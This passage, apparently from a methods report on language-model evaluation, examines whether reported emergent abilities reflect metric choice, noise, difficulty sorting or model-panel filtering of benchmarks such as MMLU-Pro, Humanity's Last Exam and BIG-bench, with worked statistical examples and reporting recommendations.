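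They also found that MMLU scores fell into two groups after resetting part of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and training it further 80 times. The unsuccessful runs scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. Part of the gap therefore came from failure to follow the format rather than lack of knowledge. Evaluators can separate the two by reporting how many answers are in a valid format.

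The choice of items can matter more than the metric. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on a special suite of tests switched back and forth during training, even when measured by the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, but was stable on ten common datasets. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but these describe the structure of language and not success at a task.

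*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It also explains that a model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns many small abilities abruptly, at different times. A smooth average over varied items therefore does not show that the model improves smoothly on each of them.

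*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible and accounting for task difficulty before claiming emergence. Evaluators can report both exact match and a continuous score, with items grouped by difficulty and answer length. If exact match jumps only for long answers while the continuous score rises steadily, the scoring rule is the likely cause of the jump.

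### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo found that a U-shaped trend on hard MMLU questions and an inverted U on easy ones roughly cancelled out, which kept the average flat before it jumped. If this is right, a flat average can hide large changes that an evaluator could use to anticipate a jump.

However, Wu and Lo calculated difficulty from the same small models whose trends they then plotted, so a question may count as hard because those models happened to do badly on it. Suppose that 36 small models guess independently on thousands of equally difficult four-option questions. If we sort the questions into ten equal groups by how many models got them right, the same 36 models will average about 13% on the "hardest" group and 38% on the "easiest". A larger model that also guesses will score about 25% on both, so performance will seem to improve with scale on the hard questions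 and get worse on the easy ones.

Wu and Lo's main measure should suffer less from this problem, because probabilities vary less by luck than right and wrong answers do. When they used accuracy instead, scores on the hardest groups fell below the guessing rate. Either tempting wrong options or the sorting could cause this.

Using more models reduces the influence of luck but not of shared habits. Suppose the smallest models give each of four options a probability of 25%. Medium-sized models, which have all trained on similar text, share a favourite option on each question. They give it 40% and each of the others 20%. If the favourite is unrelated to the right answer, it will be right on a quarter of the questions. Sorting by the models' results puts the questions where the favourite is right in the easy group and the rest in the hard group. Suppose also that larger models lose the habit before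 they learn the subject. The probability of the right answer, in per cent, then changes as follows.

| Group | Smallest | Medium | Larger, before learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" quarter | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| "Hard" three quarters | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| All questions | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Once even larger models learn the subject, scores rise in both groups. The groups' curves form a U-shape and an inverted U, and their average stays flat and then rises suddenly, even though every question is equally difficult.

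Wu and Lo's explanation may still be right. They found no U-shapes on ARC, a set of science questions, or on HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of a description. So the method does not always create the pattern. But Du and colleagues found that performance on HellaSwag improves from the start, and once models are no longer guessing, luck and arbitrary habits have less influence on which questions count as hard.

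A better design would rank the questions by difficulty using some of the small models and plot the scores of the others. If the U-shapes come from luck, they should disappear in the second group. Models from the same developer should all go in one group, since they are the most likely to share habits, but models from different developers may also share them because their training data overlap. Human difficulty labels, like those that Meng and colleagues used, avoid this problem, though the questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

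Researchers have separated the models in this way for other purposes. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated item difficulty from 102 models, leaving out the six models under test and their close relatives. Truong and colleagues estimated it from models trained on five mixtures of data and tested the results on models trained on 20 other mixtures. Neither study tested the U-shapes, and their item response models could not represent one, because in them the chance of success on an item moves in only one direction as ability rises.

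In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that does not depend on sorting questions by difficulty. They ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark, collected 20 answers per question from each, and flagged questions where weaker models beat stronger ones by more than random variation would explain. With three series of models, they flagged 27% to 32% of MMLU questions, but only 4% to 8% of questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The MMLU reversals only partly support Wu and Lo, because a reversal need not be U-shaped and can also come from a faulty question or one model's quirks.

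The choice of models also affects the results. On GSM8K, Hu and colleagues flagged 4% of questions with a series of Qwen2.5 models and 28% with a series of models from several developers. Evaluators who report reversals, or difficulty estimated from models, should therefore repeat the analysis with a second series.

### Predicting curves and adapting the test

Truong and colleagues use item response models to predict scaling curves. They found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Given the items' difficulties, they can calculate the chance of success on each item at a given level of compute, then average the chances over any set of items. A builder could use this method to compare the curve for the items kept with the expected curve for the items left out.

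Their data cover 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In one experiment, they split each benchmark into easy and hard questions, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy ones, and predicted the curve for the hard ones. The predictions were close to the measured curves, and abilities estimated on the easier version of ARC also predicted results on the harder version. If this holds for larger models, results on easy questions could reveal progress that scores on hard questions do not yet show.

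However, the experiment does not forecast emergence. To predict the hard curve, Truong and colleagues needed the difficulty of the hard questions, which they estimated from other models' answers. Nobody has such estimates for an ability that no model has shown. They also split the questions by the average results of all checkpoints, including those whose curves they predicted. The largest models had only 1 billion parameters, far fewer than many of the models in which researchers first reported emergent abilities.

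The method found no useful trend on HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) or WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Truong and colleagues attribute this to items that are too alike. The standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on the harder version of ARC. Items of similar difficulty also make a steep curve more likely, so the method may be least reliable on the benchmarks that most need checking.

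Their formulas also lack a floor for guessing, which amounts to setting c to zero. A model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time, and without a floor the formula counts some of those correct guesses as ability. The formulas of Hofmann and colleagues have no floor either. This omission matters most for weak models, whose scores form the flat part of an emergent curve.

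Continuous scores make it easier to estimate difficulty. In simulations of the simplest item response model, Truong and colleagues recovered the difficulty of 100 questions almost perfectly from the answer probabilities of two language models. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, they needed at least 64 language models. The simulated probabilities contained very little noise, so real tests are likely to need more than two language models even with continuous scores.

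Hofmann and colleagues also change which items each model receives. After every answer, their program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that should improve the estimate most, usually one that the model has about an even chance of getting right. Later checkpoints in a training run therefore receive harder questions than early ones. On HellaSwag, OLMo2-7B's accuracy barely changed over the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability kept rising. The method could also reveal hidden progress when accuracy is near the floor, if the benchmark has easy enough questions.

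Evaluators who match question difficulty to each model have to plot ability instead of accuracy, because a model that always receives questions at its own level gets about half of them right, however able it is. A smooth ability curve doesn't prove that learning was smooth, because the size of each step depends on the formula used to estimate ability and on the estimated difficulty of the items.

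The difficulty estimates are least informative at the top of the scale, because all questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly received the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly with newer models. Until the estimates are updated, the test cannot show whether a new model that solves such questions has passed one level of difficulty or several.

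## Filter items with models, and measure what the filter does

Evaluators learn little from a benchmark once most new models score near its maximum. Benchmark builders then want harder items, and an easy way to find them is to drop the ones that current models get right.

Some benchmark builders filter items with a single model or model family, as TruthfulQA's builders did with GPT-3. Others use a filter panel, a group of models whose answers together decide which items stay. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives two examples. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 programming tasks, selected partly because fewer than half of a panel had solved them.

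The builders of BIG-Bench Hard filtered whole tasks, cutting BIG-bench from more than 200 tasks to 23. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their criteria. The builders dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, and every task that used neither multiple choice nor exact match. The remaining tasks all have all-or-nothing scoring, which makes sudden jumps more likely.

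Benchmark builders can also collect new questions and keep those that models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) invited experts to submit difficult academic questions and tried each one on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed after more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers reduced these to a public exam of 2,500.

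*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with a harder one, and revised each replacement until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it. In one task, longer true-or-false expressions were still too easy for one of these models, because it evaluated them with a line of Python. The final version of that task therefore includes statements in words, which code cannot evaluate directly.

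These benchmarks have saturated at different rates. By early 2025, the best models scored over 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped reporting it. The best model at the time averaged 44.8% on its successor, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes top scores there as modest, though only in passing. In the first published results for Humanity's Last Exam, no model scored above 13.4%. In April 2026, *FUSE* (2026) called the exam unsaturated and reported 52.1% accuracy on 649 of its questions. The subset excludes questions with no correct response, so the figure overstates performance on the whole exam. MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard are still used to compare models.

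### How a filter can manufacture a jump

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items. A model always solves 300 of them, never solves another 300, and solves the other 400 half the time, so it scores about 50% on the pool. A builder runs the model once and keeps only the items it gets wrong, which are the 300 it never solves and about 200 of the 400 it sometimes solves. The model's recorded score on these roughly 500 items is zero.

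Suppose a successor has the same chance as the first model of solving each item. It solves about half of the 200 uncertain items, so it scores about 100 / 500 = 20%. The first model would also score about 20% if it took the test again. The apparent improvement is regression to the mean, because the builder selected uncertain items that the first model had failed by chance.

Filtering items with a panel of models can produce a curve that fits the definition of emergence. Suppose three models of increasing size all solve the same 300 easy items and fail the same 300 hard ones. They solve another 400 uncertain items 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. A builder keeps only the items that all three models get wrong, which leaves the 300 hard items and about 126 uncertain ones. A fourth, larger model is no better than the third. The table gives the scores in per cent.

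| Model | Whole pool | Kept items, answers used by the filter | Kept items, fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 42 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Fourth, outside the panel | 50 | 15 | 15 |

In the whole pool, performance improved steadily up to the third model and then stopped improving. But if an evaluator plots the filter's records for the first three models with a new result for the fourth, the ability seems to emerge at the fourth model. Fresh answers from all four models show the same pattern as the whole pool, though with much lower scores.

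A successor can also make real gains on the filtered items. In the first example, if the successor solved 100 of the 300 hardest items half the time, it would score 55% on the pool and 30% on the kept items. Its score on the kept items would be 30 points above the first model's recorded zero, but only 10 points above the first model's score on a fresh run.

Builders can reduce the effect by running the filter model several times and dropping any item it solves even once. In the first example, an equally able successor would score 12.5% after two filtering runs, 7% after three and 2% after five. Filtering whole tasks is also less affected by chance than filtering each question on one answer, because a task score averages over many questions. If a model's true score on a 200-question task is 70%, a single measurement has a standard error of about 3 points.

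Humanity's Last Exam accepted exact-answer questions only if every filter model had failed them. When the filter models took the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. Reviewers also helped revise questions after the filter, which may have made some easier.

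DeepSeek-R1, which was not on the panel, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. This would look like a new ability compared with a score of zero, but o1 scored 7.8% on the same questions in the rerun.

A rerun can still understate the problem. If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, it will fail the same items again, while an equally able model from another developer will solve some of them. Evaluators therefore also need scores from models of similar ability that were not used to filter the items.

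### Filtering against one model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filter model matters. They filtered four English datasets with each of 18 models, using an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random samples of a model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that these classifiers reliably get right, and repeats the process.

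Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests. In one dataset, MNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this is probably noise, because when all the scores fall into a narrow band near chance, a few questions can decide the ranking. But noise does not explain why filtering most disadvantaged the model used as the filter. When Phang and colleagues filtered with the same pretrained model that they were evaluating, that model fell in the ranking in almost every case and never rose. The evaluated copies had been fine-tuned separately, so a shared starting point was enough to cause the drop.

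They found a similar pattern in ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool particular models. The target in the second and third rounds was RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at chance on these questions, the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. A plot of these scores against model strength could look like emergence. The DeBERTa models may be better at such questions, but RoBERTa-Large's score should not count as evidence of what models of its size can do.

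### Faulty questions survive

A question with a wrong answer key is very likely to pass a filter for difficulty, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key, and no model gave the answer in the key. All 2,100 of those questions would pass the filter, and they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers.

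Reviewers can catch some wrong reference answers, but those for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. When Phang and colleagues filtered natural-language datasets, stronger filter models left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, though disagreement can mean that a question is ambiguous or hard rather than that its answer is wrong.

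In *HLE-Verified* (2026), eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on a revised version of the exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. A model loses a point to a wrong answer key only if it gives the right answer. Such errors therefore lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, and can hide a real improvement at the top of a scaling curve.

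### What a vote does to the voter's score

A panel spreads the decision over several models, but each member's vote can still lower its own score. Li proves that if a filter keeps the items few members solve, and the same answers are used for voting and scoring, a member's own vote can never raise its score on the kept items.

In a small example based on Li's, models A, B, C and D attempt four items, and the filter keeps an item if fewer than two models solve it.

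| Item | How many of B, C and D solve it | Model A | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | solves it | 1 | keep |
| 2 | 2 | solves it | 3 | remove |
| 3 | 1 | fails | 1 | keep |
| 4 | 1 | solves it | 2 | remove |

A's vote doesn't affect items 1 and 2, but it decides whether the filter keeps items 3 and 4, where exactly one other model succeeds. The filter keeps item 3, which A fails, and removes item 4, which A solves, so A scores 50% on the kept set of items 1 and 3.

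If an outside model, E, replaces A in the filter, A's score depends on how E answers items 3 and 4. If E solves item 3 and fails item 4, the filter keeps items 1 and 4, and A scores 100%. If E fails both, the filter keeps items 1, 3 and 4, and A scores 67%. If E solves both, the filter keeps only item 1, and A scores 100%. If E answers as A did, A still scores 50%. In all four cases, A scores at least as high as it did when it was part of the filter.

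The general result follows from the same reasoning. Let n be the number of items kept when A votes. Let e be the number kept only when A votes, and l the number kept only when E votes. If A's score on the set chosen with E's vote is s, then by leaving the panel A gains

[e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n.

No part of this can be negative. When E solves item 3 and fails item 4, e, l and s are all 1 and n is 2, so the gain is 50 points.

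To measure the effect in real benchmarks, Li drew random panels of models from archived results. Li compared each member's score when an outside model replaced it with its score when the same outsider replaced another member. On BigCodeBench, voting on the panel lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points with 8 models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, the average drop was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64.

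Reducing the penalty to one point would take roughly 35 models on BigCodeBench, where the penalty multiplied by the panel size stayed between about 32 and 38. On MMLU, that product grew with the panel and reached 66, which implies about 66 models. MMLU-Pro used eight models, and Humanity's Last Exam used at most six for any question.

Scoring models on fresh answers, which were not used in the vote, removes only part of the penalty. BigCodeBench has a detailed prompt and a short prompt for each task. When panels of eight models voted with their answers to the detailed prompts, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the short prompts, so about a third of the penalty remained. Li's proof does not cover this case, because a model can succeed on a second attempt after failing on the first.

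Models related to the voters also score slightly lower. Li compared panels of eight that had four members from one model family with panels that had only one. Non-voting models from that family scored 0.66 points lower under the panels with four, relative to similar models from other families. This effect is small compared with the penalty for voting, but it applies to every model in the family, and a scaling curve often consists of a single family.

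### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

Li also examined a real filter, the one used to build MMLU-Pro. Li matched text to find 6,580 of the original 14,042 MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro, then checked how often two models swapped rank order between the full set and the kept questions. Li compared this with random subsets that had the same number of questions per subject, and then with subsets that also matched the questions' estimated difficulty and the position of the right answer. The ranges below cover the central 95% of results from these subsets.

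| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs that changed order | Random subsets | Matched subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 filter models and 70 unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | – |
| Those scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | – |
| Pairs of unrelated models | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 46–63 |
| The same, both above the guessing floor | 241 | 3 | 0–4 | 1–5 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 34–44 |

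Most of the changes in model order that the first row shows after filtering involved models that scored close to chance on the kept questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on them, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

The crowding near the floor matters for emergence even when the order of the models does not. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on the full set all scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%. Suppose one model scores 39% on the full set and 27% on the kept half. By the weighted average from the first section, it answered about 51% of the removed questions correctly. The filter hides that progress, which lengthens the flat part of a scaling curve.

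The last row suggests that the filter affects particular models. Models from the Llama-2 line accounted for four of the eight votes, and their descendants changed order with unrelated models far more often than expected from the matched subsets. When Li included these descendants and those of the other filter models, 36 pairs changed order by more than sampling error could explain. In all 36, the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

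This design cannot show that the panel's votes caused these changes. MMLU-Pro's builders reviewed the questions after filtering them, and their release does not record which step removed a question. The votes are not available. If the builders edited a question's text, Li's matching counted it as removed. The matched subsets were up to about two points easier than the kept questions, and the difficulty estimates contain errors. The questions may also differ in content or in how well they separate strong models from weak ones.

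BigCodeBench-Hard is less concerning. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 changed order between the hard tasks and the full benchmark, but random sets of the same size (148 tasks) reordered between 615 and 975 pairs. The hard set's small size alone could explain the reordering.

### Reducing the effect and reporting it

The most direct remedy is to select items with some models and score others. No model on a scaling curve should be used to select its items, and preferably no close relative either. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used a similar separation to reweight questions. It learned the weights from small and medium-sized models, then tested whether the reweighted benchmarks correctly ranked models with more than 70 billion parameters by helpfulness. The share of model pairs ranked correctly rose from 54% to 78% with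 one automatic judge of helpfulness, and from 48% to 62% with another. Choices based on smaller models can therefore carry over to larger ones, but how well they do depends on what the benchmark is meant to predict.

Using different models for filtering and evaluation removes the penalty for models that vote in the filter, but the kept items are still harder than the pool as a whole, and that alone can make a curve look emergent. To make a claim about the whole pool, a benchmark builder should also run the evaluated models on a random sample of the removed items and take a weighted average of the two scores.

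A varied panel reduces the disadvantage for any one model family, though Li did not test whether it produces a more accurate ranking. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different filter models for the same reason, but add that this would cost more and would still favour questions with disputed answers.

If some models on the curve voted in the filter, evaluators should run them again, replace the recorded scores with the new ones, and mark those models on the plot. Evaluators can then estimate the remaining penalty by comparing those models with unrelated models of similar ability.

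Readers can check all this only if builders describe the filter. Li recommends that they name the panel's models and their families, state the threshold and how they treat ties, and say whether any scored answers were also used as votes. They should also publish each model's result on each item. If these results include the removed items, anyone can recalculate the kept set without a given model's vote. Li could not do this for MMLU-Pro because its votes were missing.

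Developers may train on a benchmark's questions if they are published. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that openness about procedures makes benchmarks more valid but openness about questions makes them less valid, so they recommend publishing the procedures and protecting the live questions. A builder can do both by releasing right-or-wrong results by question number, without the text.

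Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested their own filter for bias. Their benchmark measures whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They began with 3,350 requests and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused. Since refusing is the right answer, this filter could favour models from the same families as those five instead of penalising them.

The team compared 15 models from the five families on the panel with three general-purpose models from other families. The panel families' models averaged about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point safety scale. A test across models gave p = 0.30, and the team concluded that the scores reflect real differences in safety. But with only three outside models, the test could detect only very large effects. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the data are consistent with anything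 from almost no advantage to a large one.

The team also notes that without the Claude and GPT models, the panel's families score slightly lower on average than families outside it. But those two families had the highest scores, so leaving them out necessarily lowers the panel's average. Their high scores could come from better safety training, the filter or both, and a comparison between families cannot separate these causes. The team acknowledges the small sample and says it cannot rule out a remaining effect.

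The team could run a better test with the votes the filter recorded. For each family, it could keep only the requests that at least two of the other four models refused, so that the family's own vote no longer matters. If the family's lead over the outside models shrank on those requests, its vote had probably helped it. This test would compare each family with itself and need no new answers from any model.

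## Label curves as emergent without selecting noise

Researchers plot a scaling curve for each task in an evaluation and look for curves that jump. A score on a limited number of items is partly luck, so among hundreds of curves a few will jump even if no model has learned anything. Reporting only the curves that jump therefore selects for luck as well as ability. BIG-bench is the best case to study because Wei and colleagues published a label for every task in it.

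### How Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks

Volunteers contributed the tasks in BIG-bench. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives a total of 204 tasks from 450 researchers, while Wei and colleagues counted 210. Contributors chose the keywords for their own tasks, such as "common sense" or "multilingual". One task about logical arguments had only 32 items, while others had more than 1,000.

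Wei and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of task tend to be emergent, so they sorted all 210 by hand.

| Label | Tasks | What the curve looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | rose predictably with model size |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | near guessing, then well above it at the largest sizes |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | near guessing for all earlier models, then well above it |
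| Flat | 45 | no model beat guessing |
| Other | 40 | none of the above |

Two of the paper's co-authors labelled the tasks together and called a task emergent only when they confidently agreed. They acknowledged that "near-random" requires judgement and published the full list so that others could check it. But because they did not first label the tasks separately, nobody can calculate how often two people would disagree about the same curve.

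The paper's chart leaves out the 40 "other" tasks. The paper gives too few test examples as one reason, but its appendix lists only three tasks under that heading. Another 27 had scores above chance that did not depend on model size, five got worse with size, and three had incomplete results. The last two were oddities, including the arithmetic task, which emerged at 1 billion parameters, too early for either emergent category. Leaving out these 40 tasks raises the share of emergent tasks from 32% to 39%.

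The logical arguments task stayed in the chart as emergent, although Wei and colleagues note that its results may be noisy because it has only 32 items. If its questions have four options, the difference in accuracy between two models that guess at random has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

The chart then ranks keywords by the share of their tasks that are emergent. Analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation and truthfulness rank highest. This ranking can also select noise, because most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks and some had only five. If 39% of tasks are emergent regardless of keyword, a keyword with five tasks has an 8% chance of reaching 80% or more, while one with 20 tasks has a chance of about 0.02%. Keywords with few tasks will therefore tend to fill both ends of the ranking. Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend.

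### What happened to the list

In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei published a longer list and asked readers to email any missing abilities. A list built this way gains entries more easily than it loses them, since few people write in when a task's jump fails to replicate. The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models* brought the list to a wider audience.

Both sides of the dispute over emergence rely on Wei's hand labels. Schaeffer and colleagues, who are critics of emergence, counted those labels when they found that two metrics account for over 92% of emergent abilities on BIG-bench, so any noise in the labels carries over into that figure.

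The labels differ between publications. Schaeffer and colleagues show the "periodic elements" task as a published example of emergence, but Wei and colleagues list it as smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that performance improved smoothly on most BIG-bench tasks, yet of the 210 hand labels, 58 are "smoothly increasing" and 67 are emergent.

### How many jumps chance produces

Suppose two models both guess on a task with 50 four-choice items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 0.061, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.061 × √2 = 0.087. A gain of 0.15 is 1.7 standard errors, so the second model will beat the first by at least that much about 4% of the time. In a collection of 200 such tasks, about eight will show a gain that large even though the second model is no better than the first.

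| Items per task | Standard error of the difference | Tasks with a gain of 15 points or more | Expected number in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.2 points | 13% | 25 |
| 50 | 8.7 points | 4% | 8 |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 0.9% | 2 |
| 200 | 4.3 points | 0.03% | fewer than 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | practically none | 0 |

With two options per question instead of four, guesses vary more, and 50 items would give about 13 false jumps in 200 tasks.

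These figures compare only two models. Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of GPT-3, which gives seven steps where a jump could appear. If all eight models guess on 50 items, just over a quarter of tasks will have a gain of at least 15 points at some step. Many of these curves fall back at the next size, and a careful reader would reject them. But if the lucky score is at the largest size, there is no larger model to check it against. If someone labels a task emergent because of a jump at the last step in any of three model families, such as GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, about 12% of tasks will qualify by chance.

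Trying several metrics gives noise more chances to look like emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that claims of emergence may fail to account for this, and estimate that BIG-bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family. Their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to only 88,000, and these combinations are not independent because many use the same model outputs. There are still enough of them for some striking curves to appear by chance.

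Noise can also make a real, gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose four models would score 25%, 32%, 39% and 46% on an unlimited supply of items. With only 50 items, each measured score has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, about as large as the 7-point steps between models. Measured scores of 26%, 28%, 30% and 50% would not be unusual, and someone labelling that curve would probably call it emergent.

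### Breakthroughness and linearity

BIG-bench's creators proposed two formulas that measure the shape of a curve without a human judge. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the scores of models in order of size. The overall change, I, is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest did. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps),

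where a step is the difference between one model's score and the next. A single large step raises the mean a great deal but barely affects the median. A late jump therefore has low linearity and high breakthroughness, while a steady climb scores the same on both. Schaeffer and colleagues use the breakthroughness formula under the name "emergence score".

Neither formula includes the number of items or the size of the jump in percentage points, so both can give misleading results when scores are noisy. The table applies them to four models on a 50-item test.

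| Curve | Scores, % | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 24, 44, 64, 84 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Late jump, quiet start | 24, 26, 24, 84 | 1.7 | 30 |
| Late jump, noisy start | 20, 30, 22, 84 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Four guessing models, lucky at the end | 24, 26, 24, 38 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Four guessing models, lucky at the start | 38, 24, 26, 24 | −1.7 | −7.0 |

The fourth curve comes from models that only guess, but it has higher breakthroughness than the third, which contains a jump of more than 60 points. A guessing model has about a 3% chance of scoring 38% or more on this test. If the three smallest models tied, the median step would be zero and breakthroughness would be infinite, however small the final gain. The formulas can help sort curves for closer inspection, but a high score is evidence of emergence only if the jump is also large compared with its standard error.

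In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used the formulas to look for linear and breakthrough tasks among 74 from BIG-bench, with six OPT models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They found that the two scores were not enough to identify the patterns, so they also checked the curves by eye, and ended up with 12 linear tasks and six breakthrough tasks.

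Xia and colleagues' choices of breakthrough and linear tasks only loosely match the earlier hand labels by Wei and colleagues. Of the six breakthrough tasks, Wei and colleagues labelled three emergent and two smooth, and set one aside because it had too few examples. Of the 12 linear tasks, they labelled seven smooth, three emergent, one flat and one unrelated to model size. Some of this disagreement may be real, since the teams studied different models. Small test sets probably also contributed, because Xia and colleagues saved computation by using only multiple-choice tasks with fewer than 1,000 items.

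That restriction also allows a rough check on the hand labels. Wei and colleagues called 30 of those 74 tasks emergent (41%), compared with 37 of the other 136 (27%), a difference of about two standard errors. False jumps from small test sets could explain the difference, but the 136 also include tasks that are not multiple-choice, so test-set size may not be the reason.

### Regression to the mean

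If someone picks a task because its score jumped, the jump will on average be smaller on fresh items. This is the same regression to the mean that raises a filter model's score in a rerun, but in the other direction. The tasks with the largest measured jumps tend to be those where the largest model was lucky and the smaller ones unlucky. On fresh items, the largest model's score falls and the smaller models' scores rise, so the curve looks more gradual.

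The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation between tasks is noise. Suppose the true gains across a collection average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and follow a bell curve. The expected gain on fresh items is then

5 + r × (measured gain − 5), where r = 10² / (10² + standard error²).

With 50 items per task, the standard error is 8.7 points and r is 0.57. A task chosen because it jumped 30 points should gain about 19 points on fresh items. With 1,000 items, r is 0.96 and the expected gain is 29 points. If the models only guess, all of the jump is luck and the expected gain on fresh items is zero.

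Xia and colleagues replotted their six breakthrough tasks using checkpoints saved during training, and saw steady growth where the finished models had shown sudden jumps. They take this as support for the view that emergent abilities look smooth when measured more finely. They may be right, but they had chosen the tasks for their jumps in the finished models, so other checkpoints would probably show less of a jump even if finer measurement made no difference. They also report large fluctuations on individual tasks during training, which suggests that luck contributed to the jumps.

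To see whether their loss threshold also appeared on BIG-bench, Du and colleagues took four tasks that Wei and colleagues had reported as emergent. They left out one, figure-of-speech detection, because its test set was too small and its scores varied too much. Xia and colleagues list the same task as linear.

### Fix the rule, then confirm the labels

Evaluators can avoid much of this selection of noise by writing down a labelling rule before they look at the curves. A rule might require every model below some size to score within two standard errors of the floor, and the next model to score at least 15 points higher. A fixed rule applies the same judgement to every task, and evaluators can count its false labels by running it on simulated guesses. Wei and colleagues preferred to label by hand because any cut-off for "near-random" would still reflect someone's judgement. Evaluators who prefer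 to label by eye can mix simulated guessing curves in with the real ones, without saying which are which, and count how many of the simulated curves the labellers call emergent.

*Split-half confirmation* uses only the data already collected. Evaluators randomly split each task's items in half, assign labels using one half, and check them on the other. If models are guessing on 50-item tasks, 13% of the tasks will gain at least 15 points on the first 25 items by chance, and 13% of those will do so again on the second 25. This produces about three false labels in 200 tasks instead of eight. The second half also gives an estimate of the jump that selection has not inflated.

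Splitting the items raises the risk of missing real jumps. If a model truly improves from 25% to 55%, it will show a gain of at least 15 points on all 50 items together about 95% of the time, but on both halves only about 79% of the time. Splitting therefore works best for tasks with several hundred items. Items written from the same template should stay in the same half, since a model that happens to get one right will probably get the others right too.

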